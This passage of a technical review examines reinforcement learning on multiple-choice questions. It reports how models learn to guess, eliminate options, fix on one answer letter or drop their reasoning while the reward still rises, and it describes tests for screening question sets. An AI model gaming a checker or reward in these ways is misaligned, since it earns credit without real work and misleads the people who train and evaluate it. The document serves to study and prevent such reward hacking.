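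6. It moves the reasoning back to its proper place and explains itself more briefly, but some responses still exploit the reward.

The fourth stage matters most here, and the one-sentence answer about ketotifen eye drops is an example of it. Zhang and colleagues describe such responses as a shortcut that the model found through samples that happened to give the correct answer early. A model that states its answer first will usually be wrong on a hard mathematics problem but often right on a multiple-choice question, so the reward does not discourage the shortcut and it persists.

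In the fifth stage the exploit changed form. The model wrote out its steps again, but outside the section meant for them, and the formatting penalty evidently did not prevent this. By the sixth stage the responses looked much better, but the model still used the shortcut. These stages describe one small model, and other models may not go through them in the same order.

### Higher scores with options, lower scores without

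Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested their models in both formats. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, with GRPO on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on questions that still make sense when the options are gone. "How many apples are in the basket?" passes that test, and "Which of the following statements are true?" does not. MMMU contains college-level questions with images, and MMLU-Pro is a harder, text-only successor to MMLU. The scores before and after training, in per cent, were:

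| Model and test | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMMU | 51.6 → 56.4 | 21.4 → 17.1 |
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6 → 50.9 | 11.8 → 11.6 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 27.0 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5 → 47.4 | 21.1 → 20.4 |

These numbers support the claim that the gains with options did not carry over to free-form questions, which is narrower than Liu, Li and colleagues' conclusion that training on multiple-choice questions harms free-form performance. Only the 7B model's MMMU score fell much without options, and it answered about 17 fewer questions correctly out of the roughly 400 that passed the filter. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model's score hardly changed in either format.

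A later table in the same paper gives stronger evidence of actual harm. In it, the untrained 7B model gets 31.9% on MMMU without options, compared with 21.4% in the first table, probably because the later free-form tests are ReVeL versions. ReVeL is the paper's own rewriting method, which turns questions that depend on their options into true-or-false judgements. In this table, multiple-choice training lowers the 7B model's free-form score from 31.9% to 25.3% on MMMU and from 39.0% to 32.4% on MMLU-Pro, whereas the first table showed almost no effect. Across two model sizes and four benchmarks, all eight free-form scores fell and all eight multiple-choice scores rose. The evidence that free-form scores fall therefore looks solid, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the free-form test is built.

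One more comparison in that table deserves attention. When the researchers added the dataset's own free-form questions to the multiple-choice ones, the 7B model's average free-form score ended at 29.5%. It had been 28.5% before training and 24.7% after training on multiple choice alone. The average with options was 47.8% in both runs. The mixed run had more data, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it suggests that multiple-choice questions do much less damage when the model must also practise answering without options. (Rewriting the multiple-choice questions did better still on free-form tests.)

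### Runs in which multiple choice helped

The best-known success is AlphaMed, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*. They trained Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with GRPO on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. The models never saw worked examples of medical reasoning. They improved on all six tests (scores in per cent):

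| Test | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 → 76.2 | 78.4 → 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 → 64.5 | 72.5 → 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 → 80.4 | 78.5 → 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7 → 66.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical part | 42.7 → 58.4 | 55.7 → 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 → 22.1 | 21.3 → 32.6 |

The last four of the six tests come from sources not used in training. AlphaMed's 8B model also beat HuatuoGPT-o1 of the same size on all six, although HuatuoGPT-o1 had first been trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. AlphaMed's responses worked through numbered steps before answering, which Liu, Wang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning emerged from rewarding the answer letter alone.

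Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), who developed a rival model, tested the 8B AlphaMed in *MedCEG* and largely confirmed the headline result. It scored 75.4% on MedQA, against 61.6% for the original Llama. But on MedCase, a free-form diagnosis test where the original Llama scored 16.8%, they report that AlphaMed failed entirely to produce valid outputs. They then had three judge models grade the reasoning in 2,000 responses with correct answers. AlphaMed scored as low as 0.98 for logical coherence, on a scale where their own model averaged 8.64 across all criteria.

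There are reasons to be cautious about these poor results. Mu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their judges' scores fell within half a point of the human experts' only 73.6% of the time. AlphaMed's complete failure to produce valid outputs may be mostly a matter of format, since it was trained to answer with a boxed letter, and does not prove that the model had lost its medical knowledge. The coherence score is harder to dismiss because it concerns questions that the model got right. At the least, AlphaMed's accuracy does not indicate how good its arguments are. Its developers had acknowledged that all their tests were closed-ended and might not capture real clinical reasoning.

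The second success is more surprising, because it began with tasks that have no right answer. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts for writing, advice and conversation, each with two replies, one marked as better and the other as worse in a preference dataset. Their method, VMR-RLVR, shows the model both replies in random order and rewards it for picking the better one. A blind guess earns this reward half of the time, more often than it would with three or more options.

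The tests required the model to write its own replies. The comparison was with ordinary training by a reward model, using the same number of samples and the same amount of computation. The average scores over seven benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
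| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

Nearly half of the first model's 3.29-point advantage comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. In a comparison that used the same prompts for both methods, the advantage was 1.75 points. The third model, which does not write out long reasoning by default, gained only half a point and did worse on three of the seven benchmarks.

VMR-RLVR also combined multiple-choice training with another reward. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained on the choices alone, responses became very short, so they added a reward-model term, computed on ordinary prompts and weighted at a tenth. The published gains were measured with both in use.

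Two smaller results also suggest that answer options help training. In *Asking like Socrates* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, turning free-form training questions into multiple choice raised three scores by between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The reward also climbed more smoothly, but this is weak evidence of better learning, because options make it rarer for every answer in a group to be wrong. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the options in the prompt but made the model write out the chosen answer in full, with 15 distractors per question. After training on 5,500 such questions, a 7B model's exact-match score on MMLU-Pro rose from 41.5% to 51.3%. The paper reports that training without any candidate answers in the prompt gave less steady improvement and left the model more prone to guessing and reward hacking.

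### What could reconcile these results

Sorting the tests by format resolves much of the conflict. Med-RLVR, AlphaMed, and Liu, Li and colleagues' models all gained on multiple-choice tests, and the losses appeared on tests without answer options. AlphaMed's high scores and its failure on MedCase fit this pattern, although format may explain part of that failure. A team that evaluated only with multiple-choice tests would have reported all three projects as successes.

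VMR-RLVR is the exception, since it trained on choices and improved free-form writing. This may be because its questions ask which of two replies is better. Answering them requires comparing the replies, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues call "reasoning by contrast", and a model that learns to tell good writing from bad can apply that skill to its own drafts. On a question about antibiotics, a model can compare the options to get around not knowing the answer. This difference would explain why their results do not transfer easily to exam questions with a single correct answer.

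Results also depend on the source of the training questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,200 questions from each of three sources. The average score over the six tests was 59.0% after training on MedQA, 57.4% after MedMCQA and 55.7% after PubMedQA. Doubling the data helped for the first two but not for PubMedQA, where the reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 steps. They attribute this to how informative the questions are, using question length as a proxy. But the PubMedQA training set consists of yes/no questions generated automatically from abstracts, so it is also the easiest of the three to guess, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

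Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted questions by how many of five responses from the untrained 8B model were right. Adding the hardest questions to training raised scores on MedXpertQA, the most difficult test, but lowered them on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Lucky guesses could have contributed to the lower scores, since their share of rewards is highest on questions the model cannot solve. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) reports that giving less weight to apparently unsolvable questions improved process accuracy more than answer accuracy, which fits this explanation.

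The same sorting shows that real models are often less lucky than blind guessers. On the four-option version of MedQA, all five responses were wrong for 43% of the training questions, compared with the 24% expected from blind guessing. The untrained model must often have chosen the same wrong option repeatedly, although sampling with little randomness could exaggerate this. Many of the hardest questions would then produce groups with no right answer and therefore no update. A run like AlphaMed's may thus have contained far fewer lucky rewards than blind guessing would produce.

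Repetition may also explain the difference between the two projects, because repeated passes through the data give a model more opportunity to memorise the answer key. AlphaMed trained for 300 steps of 64 questions, or 19,200 in all, which is almost exactly one pass through its data. Liu, Li and colleagues trained for up to ten passes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Model size seems to matter less than what the model can already do. In Liu, Li and colleagues' experiments, the larger model lost more without options, and both AlphaMed models improved. VMR-RLVR worked best on models that already wrote long reasoning, and STaR's first cycle needed a model that performed above chance.

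### Signs that appear during a run

Some of these problems are visible before the final test, and the most obvious is a collapse in response length. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better, and the reward covered only the answer and its format. Near step 24,000, the responses grew very long and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell and stayed at nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, while the reward returned to roughly its earlier level. The model evidently no longer needed to write out its reasoning to earn the reward. The researchers call this a clear case of reward hacking.

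Response length can also give an early warning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on a single mathematics example that gave high rewards to answers without reasoning. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. This collapse came before accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The example was deliberately harmful, so an ordinary run may give less warning. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a slower collapse under plain GRPO, in which responses kept their length for a while and then shrank to almost nothing.

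Response length alone can be misleading, however. Med-RLVR's model became more concise in its third stage, when it was behaving well, and its responses grew longer in the fifth, when it was exploiting the reward. Tracking where the answer first appears is a more direct check. If a growing share of rollouts name an option in their opening sentence, the text that follows no longer determines the choice. Falling agreement between the argument and the final letter also suggests this.

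In the PubMedQA experiment, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers dropped quickly as the reward saturated, which left the model with little to learn from. The clearest evidence that a gain depends on the options is a score that rises on questions with options but stays flat on the same questions without them, as in Liu, Li and colleagues' first table. Detecting this requires a separate free-form test, because the training reward will look healthy throughout.

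### What the training record cannot settle

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that analysing the training record cannot, in general, replace such outside tests, even when the record includes every prompt, response and reward, together with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. They use "hack" for any wrong response that the checker accepts, deliberate or not.

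Two rollouts on the question about the pregnant patient both end in E, nitrofurantoin. One explains why the drug suits a bladder infection at 22 weeks, and the other makes general remarks and then guesses. The checker gives each of them 1. It would do the same if the standard of correctness were reversed, so that the first response counted as the hack and the second as sound. Every advantage, gradient and later rollout would also have the same distribution, so no method that uses only the training record can determine which standard applies.

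Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this. An alarm based on the record goes off just as often when there are no hacks as when there are some. Even if the trainer knows that hacks exist, any method for labelling a particular accepted response will be wrong at least half the time under some standard of correctness that fits the record. No automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because it would have the opposite effect under the reversed standard.

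The proof assumes that the checker stays the same during training, that it never rejects a correct response, and that the record contains no other information about correctness. The second assumption fails when the answer key is wrong, but allowing for such errors only adds to the possibilities that a trainer would have to rule out. The third assumption matters most. A doctor can tell the two rollouts apart in seconds by using medical knowledge that the record does not contain. The warning signs also depend on beliefs from outside the record, since nine-token responses are suspicious only to someone who already believes that nine tokens are too few for an argument. Monitoring can still be useful, but every monitor relies on some assumption about what good reasoning looks like, and more data from the same checker cannot test that assumption.

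Nor does the result contradict Wen and colleagues' theorem, although the record alone cannot confirm its premise that sound reasoning succeeds more often.

Moya and colleagues also used a simple artificial choice problem to simulate what can happen when nobody checks. They varied the initial share of hacks among accepted responses. With 10%, reward and correctness rose together. With 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout, although the reward kept rising. These percentages are not thresholds for multiple-choice training. The simulated hacks were a distinct kind of response that training could reinforce, so they were more like elimination than blind luck.

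They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to produce this failure and had taught the model beforehand to copy the hint. In another version, they audited a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to make wrong answers that passed the checker less probable. In that version, 95.2% of responses were correct. The audits took little effort because a program could check every digit, whereas a person or another model has to judge the reasoning in a medical or legal argument.

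## Testing a question set for guessing before training on it

Trainers can gather some of this outside evidence before a run starts by checking how often the model gets each question right under conditions that should make a right answer difficult or impossible. The five tests below are ordered roughly from the fewest resources needed to the most. They are best run on the model that will be trained, because models differ in what they can guess. The options should also be shuffled randomly on each try. Otherwise, a model that always picks C would seem to know the answer to every question whose correct answer is C.

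### Answering without reasoning

In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi k1.5, tested general question-answering data for guessing. It had a model guess the answer to each question without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. If a model can guess the answer this way, a right answer during training is weak evidence that its reasoning was sound.

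The team had already excluded multiple-choice questions, and the filter would not have suited them. With four options, chance alone would trigger it on nine in ten questions. For multiple choice, a trainer has to count the right guesses and set the threshold well above the two in eight that chance predicts:

| Remove the question if the model is right in | Removed when the model guesses blindly | Removed when it is right 60% of the time |
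|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 8 tries | 90% | 99.9% |
| at least 5 of 8 tries | 2.7% | 59% |
| at least 8 of 16 tries | 2.7% | 86% |

Sixteen short guesses cost little, since each is only a few tokens long.

The test catches questions that the model can answer from memory or from an obvious clue in the options, but it does not show which of the two the model used. For example, it also flags a question if the model remembers that nitrofurantoin suits a bladder infection in pregnancy. Removing such a question usually does little harm, because a model that always gets it right would learn nothing more from it. The test misses tricks that take several steps. A model that isn't allowed to write anything down will struggle to try out 1, 2, 3 and 4 in x³ − 2x = 21, but it can do so during training.

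An ordinary difficulty filter can't replace a test for guessing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes a filter that keeps questions with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. A four-option question that the model guesses blindly has a pass rate of about 25%, well inside that range.

### Showing the options without the question

If a model beats chance when it sees only the options, the options contain clues. On 1,000 four-option questions, blind guessing would rarely score above 28%, so even a few points above the expected 25% is evidence of clues.

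The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In 2024 Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that language models did well above chance on options alone, even when they had to answer at once in a single token. A year later, Turner and Kurzeja reached almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a decision tree that never read the questions. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown start from these results in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MedMCQA and two mathematics sets. Eleven of the 27 were reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before they answer. The study used these formats:

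| What the model sees | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question and options | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question only | Reasons, then gives a free-form answer |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Picks an option, at once if the model allows it |
| A format with options, one of them replaced by "none of the above" | As in the original format |

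Most models beat chance when given only the options. Qwen3 32B did best, scoring 13 points above chance, and even the weakest reasoning model outperformed the strongest non-reasoning model. Some non-reasoning models fell below chance because of misleading clues in the options. Results varied widely between benchmarks. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a set of everyday physical problems with two options each. The most exploitable sets were generally those written as multiple choice from the start. The sets on which models fell below chance were usually free-form ones whose distractors came from other models' wrong answers.

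Raman and colleagues also compared MMLU, which has four options per question, with the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. To put both on one scale, they used

$$\frac{n A - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $A$ is the options-only accuracy and $n$ the number of options, so that 0 means blind guessing and 1 a perfect score. Most non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU but were still at 5% to 10%. The reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro more than the non-reasoning models exploited MMLU. A trainer therefore can't assume that a set with many difficult options will pass.

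It is less clear that reasoning itself helps, because the reasoning models in that study also differed from the others in many other ways. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested the effect of reasoning in 12 models, over 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of them when the model saw the question, but in only 15 when it saw the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also found no clear benefit on legal questions. Given only the options for 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 34.3% of the time when it answered directly and 38.8% when told to go step by step, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.139). The two models that reasoned in that comparison had the highest and the lowest options-only scores. The lead that Raman and colleagues found may therefore come from how reasoning models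 are built and trained. Whatever the cause, a trainer should not skip the test because a model gives short answers.

Those 400 questions had already passed a screening test. As the paper's title suggests, the next model may be able to solve a set from the options even if the previous one could not. This is a reason to repeat the test for each new base model, and perhaps also during a long training run.

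Success on this test is not always a bad sign, because the model may have inferred the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only option that involves a drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. To tell these cases apart, *BenchMarker* also asks the model to guess the missing question. Three strong models take the test, and the question counts as having a shortcut if they choose the right answer but fail to guess the question.

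This distinction makes sense for training too. The model sees the stem, so being able to reconstruct it brings no extra reward, whereas picking the odd one out does. An options-only score alone therefore overstates the problem. However, the refinement depends on a judge model to decide whether two questions are equivalent. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set of 271 questions, compared with the 64% that calling every question sound would have given.

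A model may also recognise an exam question from its options alone because it saw the question online during pretraining. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA on the web, and medical exam questions probably have the same problem. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four-option medical questions, and some scored above 50% with the question hidden. They attribute this to statistical patterns in the options, but an options-only score cannot rule out memory.

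This test mainly misses guessing strategies that rely on information in the question. For example, a model can rule out ciprofloxacin because the patient is pregnant only if it sees the question. A set can therefore pass the test and still reward elimination on every question.

### Letting the model reason before it sees the options

To test whether a model works backwards from the options, the trainer shows it the question without the options and lets it work out an answer. The trainer then reveals the options, and the model must pick one immediately. If the model normally works backwards, its score should drop.

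Raman and colleagues turn this into a measure that leaves out whatever the model can get from the options alone:

$$E_{\text{question}} = (A_{\text{options}} - A_{\text{options only}}) - \left(A_{\text{reason first}} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions in the usual format, 30% when it sees only the options, and 60% when it reasons before seeing the options. Random guessing would score 25%, so the measure is (80 − 30) − (60 − 25) = 15 points. In their experiment, it was positive for all but one of the models they could test this way, and largest for the Qwen models. They conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-form ability as long as the model reasons only before it sees the options.

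The test is hard to use with most reasoning models because they can't answer immediately. When the options appear, these models start reasoning again and can exploit them. Raman and colleagues could include Qwen3 because its reasoning can be switched off. A trainer using another reasoning model would have to force an immediate answer, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the options.

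The last step also introduces errors, because a model may reach the right answer and then pick the wrong letter. Raman and colleagues report that this happened in 0.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Such errors would otherwise look just like exploitation, so they counted a question as right if the model got it right in either the free-form or the two-stage version.

### Replacing the right option with "none of the above"

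One test for guessing is to replace the right option in some questions with "none of the above". A model that has worked out the answer should notice that it is missing, while one that compares options will tend to pick the best of those left. The right option has to stay in the other questions, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always choosing the new option. Raman and colleagues added "none of the above" to every question. They removed the right option from one question in $n$, where $n$ is the number of options per question, and a random distractor from each of the others, so that the new option was right as often as any other. (They shuffled the options, so their wording was "No other option is correct".) Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the right option in every question, which is simpler but lets a model get a perfect score without working out any answers.

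The replacement also works with the options-only format, where it brought most benchmarks closer to chance and cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6% to 5.3%. The reduction is partly an artefact, because without a question, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.8% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a trick question.

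With the question visible, reasoning models that reasoned freely before seeing the altered options lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy. DeepSeek R1 70B handled the change fairly well. When it chose "none of the above", it was right 85% of the time, though it found only 58% of the questions where that was the answer. Raman and colleagues write that most reasoning models follow this pattern, but their table does not support this. QwQ 32B, for instance, was right only 21% of the time when it chose the new option. For a model like that, the test measures confusion about the format as much as reliance on elimination.

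Many exam questions are also unsuitable because they ask for the best option rather than the only correct one. If nitrofurantoin is removed from the question about the pregnant patient, a doctor could defend ampicillin, which is also considered safe in pregnancy, as the best remaining drug. The new key would then be wrong, and a model that reasons well would lose a point. The test works better on calculations and facts with a single answer.

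### Comparing with free-form accuracy

The most complete test compares the score with options to the score without them. It catches every use of the options, whether the clues lie in the options themselves or in how they relate to the question. Some difference is to be expected from luck alone, so Raman and colleagues correct for guessing. With $A_{\text{options}}$ for the accuracy with options and $A_{\text{free}}$ for the free-form accuracy, they define exploitation as

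$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{n}\right) - A_{\text{free}} \cdot \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is easier to understand after rearranging:

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left[A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{n}\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the score of a model that answers every question it can solve in free form and guesses blindly on the rest. $E$ is the real model's score minus that term. For example, suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 50% without options. Knowledge and blind guessing would give it 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%, so its exploitation is 17.5 points.

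The same two scores give a rough estimate of $\beta$, the rate at which unsound reasoning reaches the right option. Assume that the model also gets right, with options, every question that it can answer in free form. The other 30 points must then come from the 50% of questions that it can't answer, so

$$\hat\beta = \frac{A_{\text{options}} - A_{\text{free}}}{1 - A_{\text{free}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

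When this model does not know the answer to a question, it picks the right option 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guesser. This rate is often more useful to a trainer than $E$, because the maximum possible $E$ falls as free-form accuracy rises. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so even a perfect score with options would have given it an $E$ of only about 17 points. A model that scored 50% without options could reach 37.5 points.

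Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. Nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers added the expected gain from guessing to the free-form score. Reasoning models generally exploited the options more than other models did. Among reasoning models, size did not predict exploitation, and the three that exploited the options most had fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options and the better ones could differ only in the free-form score.

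Such gaps can arise when a model makes a small error, finds that its result is not on the list, and picks the nearest option. This accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without. It was much more common in some of the other models, at 86% for Gemma 3 12B. A model that does this is still using the list, and during training it would receive the full reward for a wrong calculation.

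The free-form grading is the weak point because it can reject right answers. Raman and colleagues graded with a short program instead of a judge model. The program rounds the number in the key to as many decimals as the model gave and compares the two, or it checks whether two formulas are algebraically equal. It can therefore reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as one with a unit attached. Every wrongly rejected answer lowers $A_{\text{free}}$ and raises $E$. If the model in the example knew 60% of the answers, but the program rejected one in six of its right ones, the recorded score would be 50%. The true exploitation would then be 10 points, not 17.5. Since the options-only scores were never more than 13 points above chance, most of a 30-point gap must come from ordinary guessing, from using the options together with the question, or from strict grading. The published totals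 do not separate these causes, so the ranking of models is better supported than the size of the gaps.

Cocchieri and colleagues graded more leniently. One judge model matches each free-form answer to one of the original options. If none matches, a second, stronger model decides whether the answer is still correct. The first judge agreed with human annotators in 95.5% of 300 cases. A medical expert reviewed 200 verdicts from the second judge, which had the harder task, and found about 81% fully correct and another 7% partly correct. This kind of grading is probably better for medicine and law, where two correct answers seldom have the same wording.

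Their benchmark also shows how much of a question set this test can cover. A model rewrote each question without its options and discarded those that made no sense alone. This kept 1,259 of 1,273 MedQA questions, about 82% of the medical questions in MMLU, and roughly 70% of MedMCQA. Raman and colleagues instead filtered out questions by searching for phrases such as "which of the following", which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The comparison applies only to the questions that remain, and the discarded ones, which depend on their options, may well be the easiest to exploit.

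*ReMedQA* combines several tests into one score. Each question appears in seven versions, including the standard format, a free-form version, one with "none of the provided options" in place of the right answer, and one that asks for all the wrong options. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share on which its answer never changes. A model that is right 95% of the time in each version, with independent errors, would have a ReAcc of only 70%, so a low value is not proof of guessing. Cocchieri and colleagues report that medically trained models were no more reliable than general ones.

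Removing the options sometimes raises scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from HiToM, a set of puzzles about what one character believes that another believes. The scores of reasoning models rose substantially, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When they could see the options, the reasoning models had often stopped deducing and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Cocchieri and colleagues likewise found that smaller models were often better at free-form answers than at multiple choice. Options can thus help on some questions and mislead on others, and the two effects may cancel out, leaving an average gap near zero. It is safer to compare scores with and without options for each question, or at least for each topic.

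Prompt layout adds noise to all of these comparisons. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tried 48 equivalent ways of printing the options under an image question, such as labeling them (A) or a. and separating them with commas or line breaks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% on one benchmark, and another model's accuracy varied by almost 50 points on a different benchmark. A trainer should run every test in the layout planned for training and treat a gap of a few points as weak evidence.

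### Keep, drop or convert

If a question makes sense without its options, the trainer can convert it to free form, using the version already written for the comparison test. If a question depends on its options and the model can solve it from the options alone or without reasoning, the trainer can drop it or replace its distractors. The trainer can keep the other questions that depend on their options. Developers have mostly set one policy for all multiple-choice questions instead of deciding question by question.

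For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI's team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, because a model can too easily get credit for a right answer after wrong reasoning. ByteDance's team instead turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones to rule out guessing, according to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the report on the model that Guo and colleagues call Seed-Thinking-v1.5. *FEVO* (2025), on models for finance, describes the same conversion and gives reward hacking as the reason. Its developers also used the individual options to write several free-form questions from one original, and ended up with 32,000 questions.

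Microsoft AI combined all three policies in 2026. About 10.6% of the more than five million problems in its science and mathematics data were originally multiple choice. The team reported that these questions "can often be solved by guessing, providing an unreliable reward signal". A model rewrote each question three times, and the team dropped those whose versions disagreed. It kept a small fraction in the original format to keep the model being trained familiar with it.

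NVIDIA still uses multiple-choice questions on a large scale to train its open models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the questions as difficult, but lucky guesses account for a larger share of the reward on hard questions than on easier ones.

The best argument for keeping the options is Guo and colleagues' point about penalising misconceptions. But according to the 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made, so penalising that choice would not reliably target the misconception behind it. In a study of real ChatGPT conversations cited by Raman and colleagues, only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. For a model with similar users, the most sensible default seems to be to convert the questions that can be converted and keep a small, tested remainder, much as Microsoft AI did.

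## Keeping the options: shuffling, adding and strengthening wrong answers

A trainer who keeps some multiple-choice questions can still change their options. Shuffling them is easiest, since only their order changes. Adding or replacing distractors takes more work, because someone has to write the new ones and check that they are wrong.

### What shuffling removes

Language models often favour an option because of its position or letter. According to *SCOPE* (2025), Chujie Zheng's team was the first to measure this bias at scale, in 2023. The team also proposed a correction called PriDe. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that PriDe rotates the options on a small sample of questions to estimate how much the model prefers each letter, then divides that preference out of the model's probabilities on the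 remaining questions. This corrects a test score, but in training the reward depends on the letter the model writes, so the questions themselves have to change.

Newer models still react to option order, although average scores may not show it because about as many answers can become right as become wrong. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one point. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) similarly found that shuffling made little difference to how visual cues biased Qwen3.5-9B. But *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which used 20 options per question, found that a new order changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's individual answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options to which the model gave almost no probability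 still changed 15.3% and 6.0%.

Training can turn a model's mild preference for one option into a habit of almost always choosing it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, converted school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on them with GRPO, either with the options shuffled or with the right answer always at A. On a shuffled test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. After training with the right answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%.

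Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one example, the model correctly calculated the difference between an \$11 juice box and a \$9 one as \$2, which was option D, but answered A. In 29% of the 1.5B model's responses, the reasoning reached the right number but the final option was wrong. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut. The training schedule probably encouraged the shortcut, since it trained the models to give first only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and only at the end reasoning followed by a letter.

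Shuffling the options from the start is better than trying to correct a bias towards A later. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered, but two of the three runs of the 1.5B model still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions.

Lopsided data like this also exist outside experiments. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the source file of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, always lists the right answer first. People in the study saw the questions in that order and chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other sets. The paper interprets this as a sign of position bias, but 38.2% is also their accuracy, since the first option was always right.

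Shuffling removes the advantage of a favourite letter and nothing else. Suppose that in a set of four-option questions, C is right 40% of the time and the longest option is right 45% of the time. These are the success rates of four ways to choose without solving the question:

| Way of choosing | Before shuffling | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick C | 40% | 25% |
| Guess blindly | 25% | 25% |
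| Pick the longest option | 45% | 45% |
| Rule out two distractors, then guess | 50% | 50% |

On the question about the pregnant patient, a model can still rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline after the options are shuffled. Shuffling can also break a question's wording. That question includes the option "none of the above", which makes no sense at the top of the list and needs rewording before the options are shuffled.

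Shuffling also doesn't remove the effect of layout. Rosenthal and colleagues controlled for option order and still found that GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on one image benchmark, depending on how they printed the option letters and separators.

### How often to shuffle

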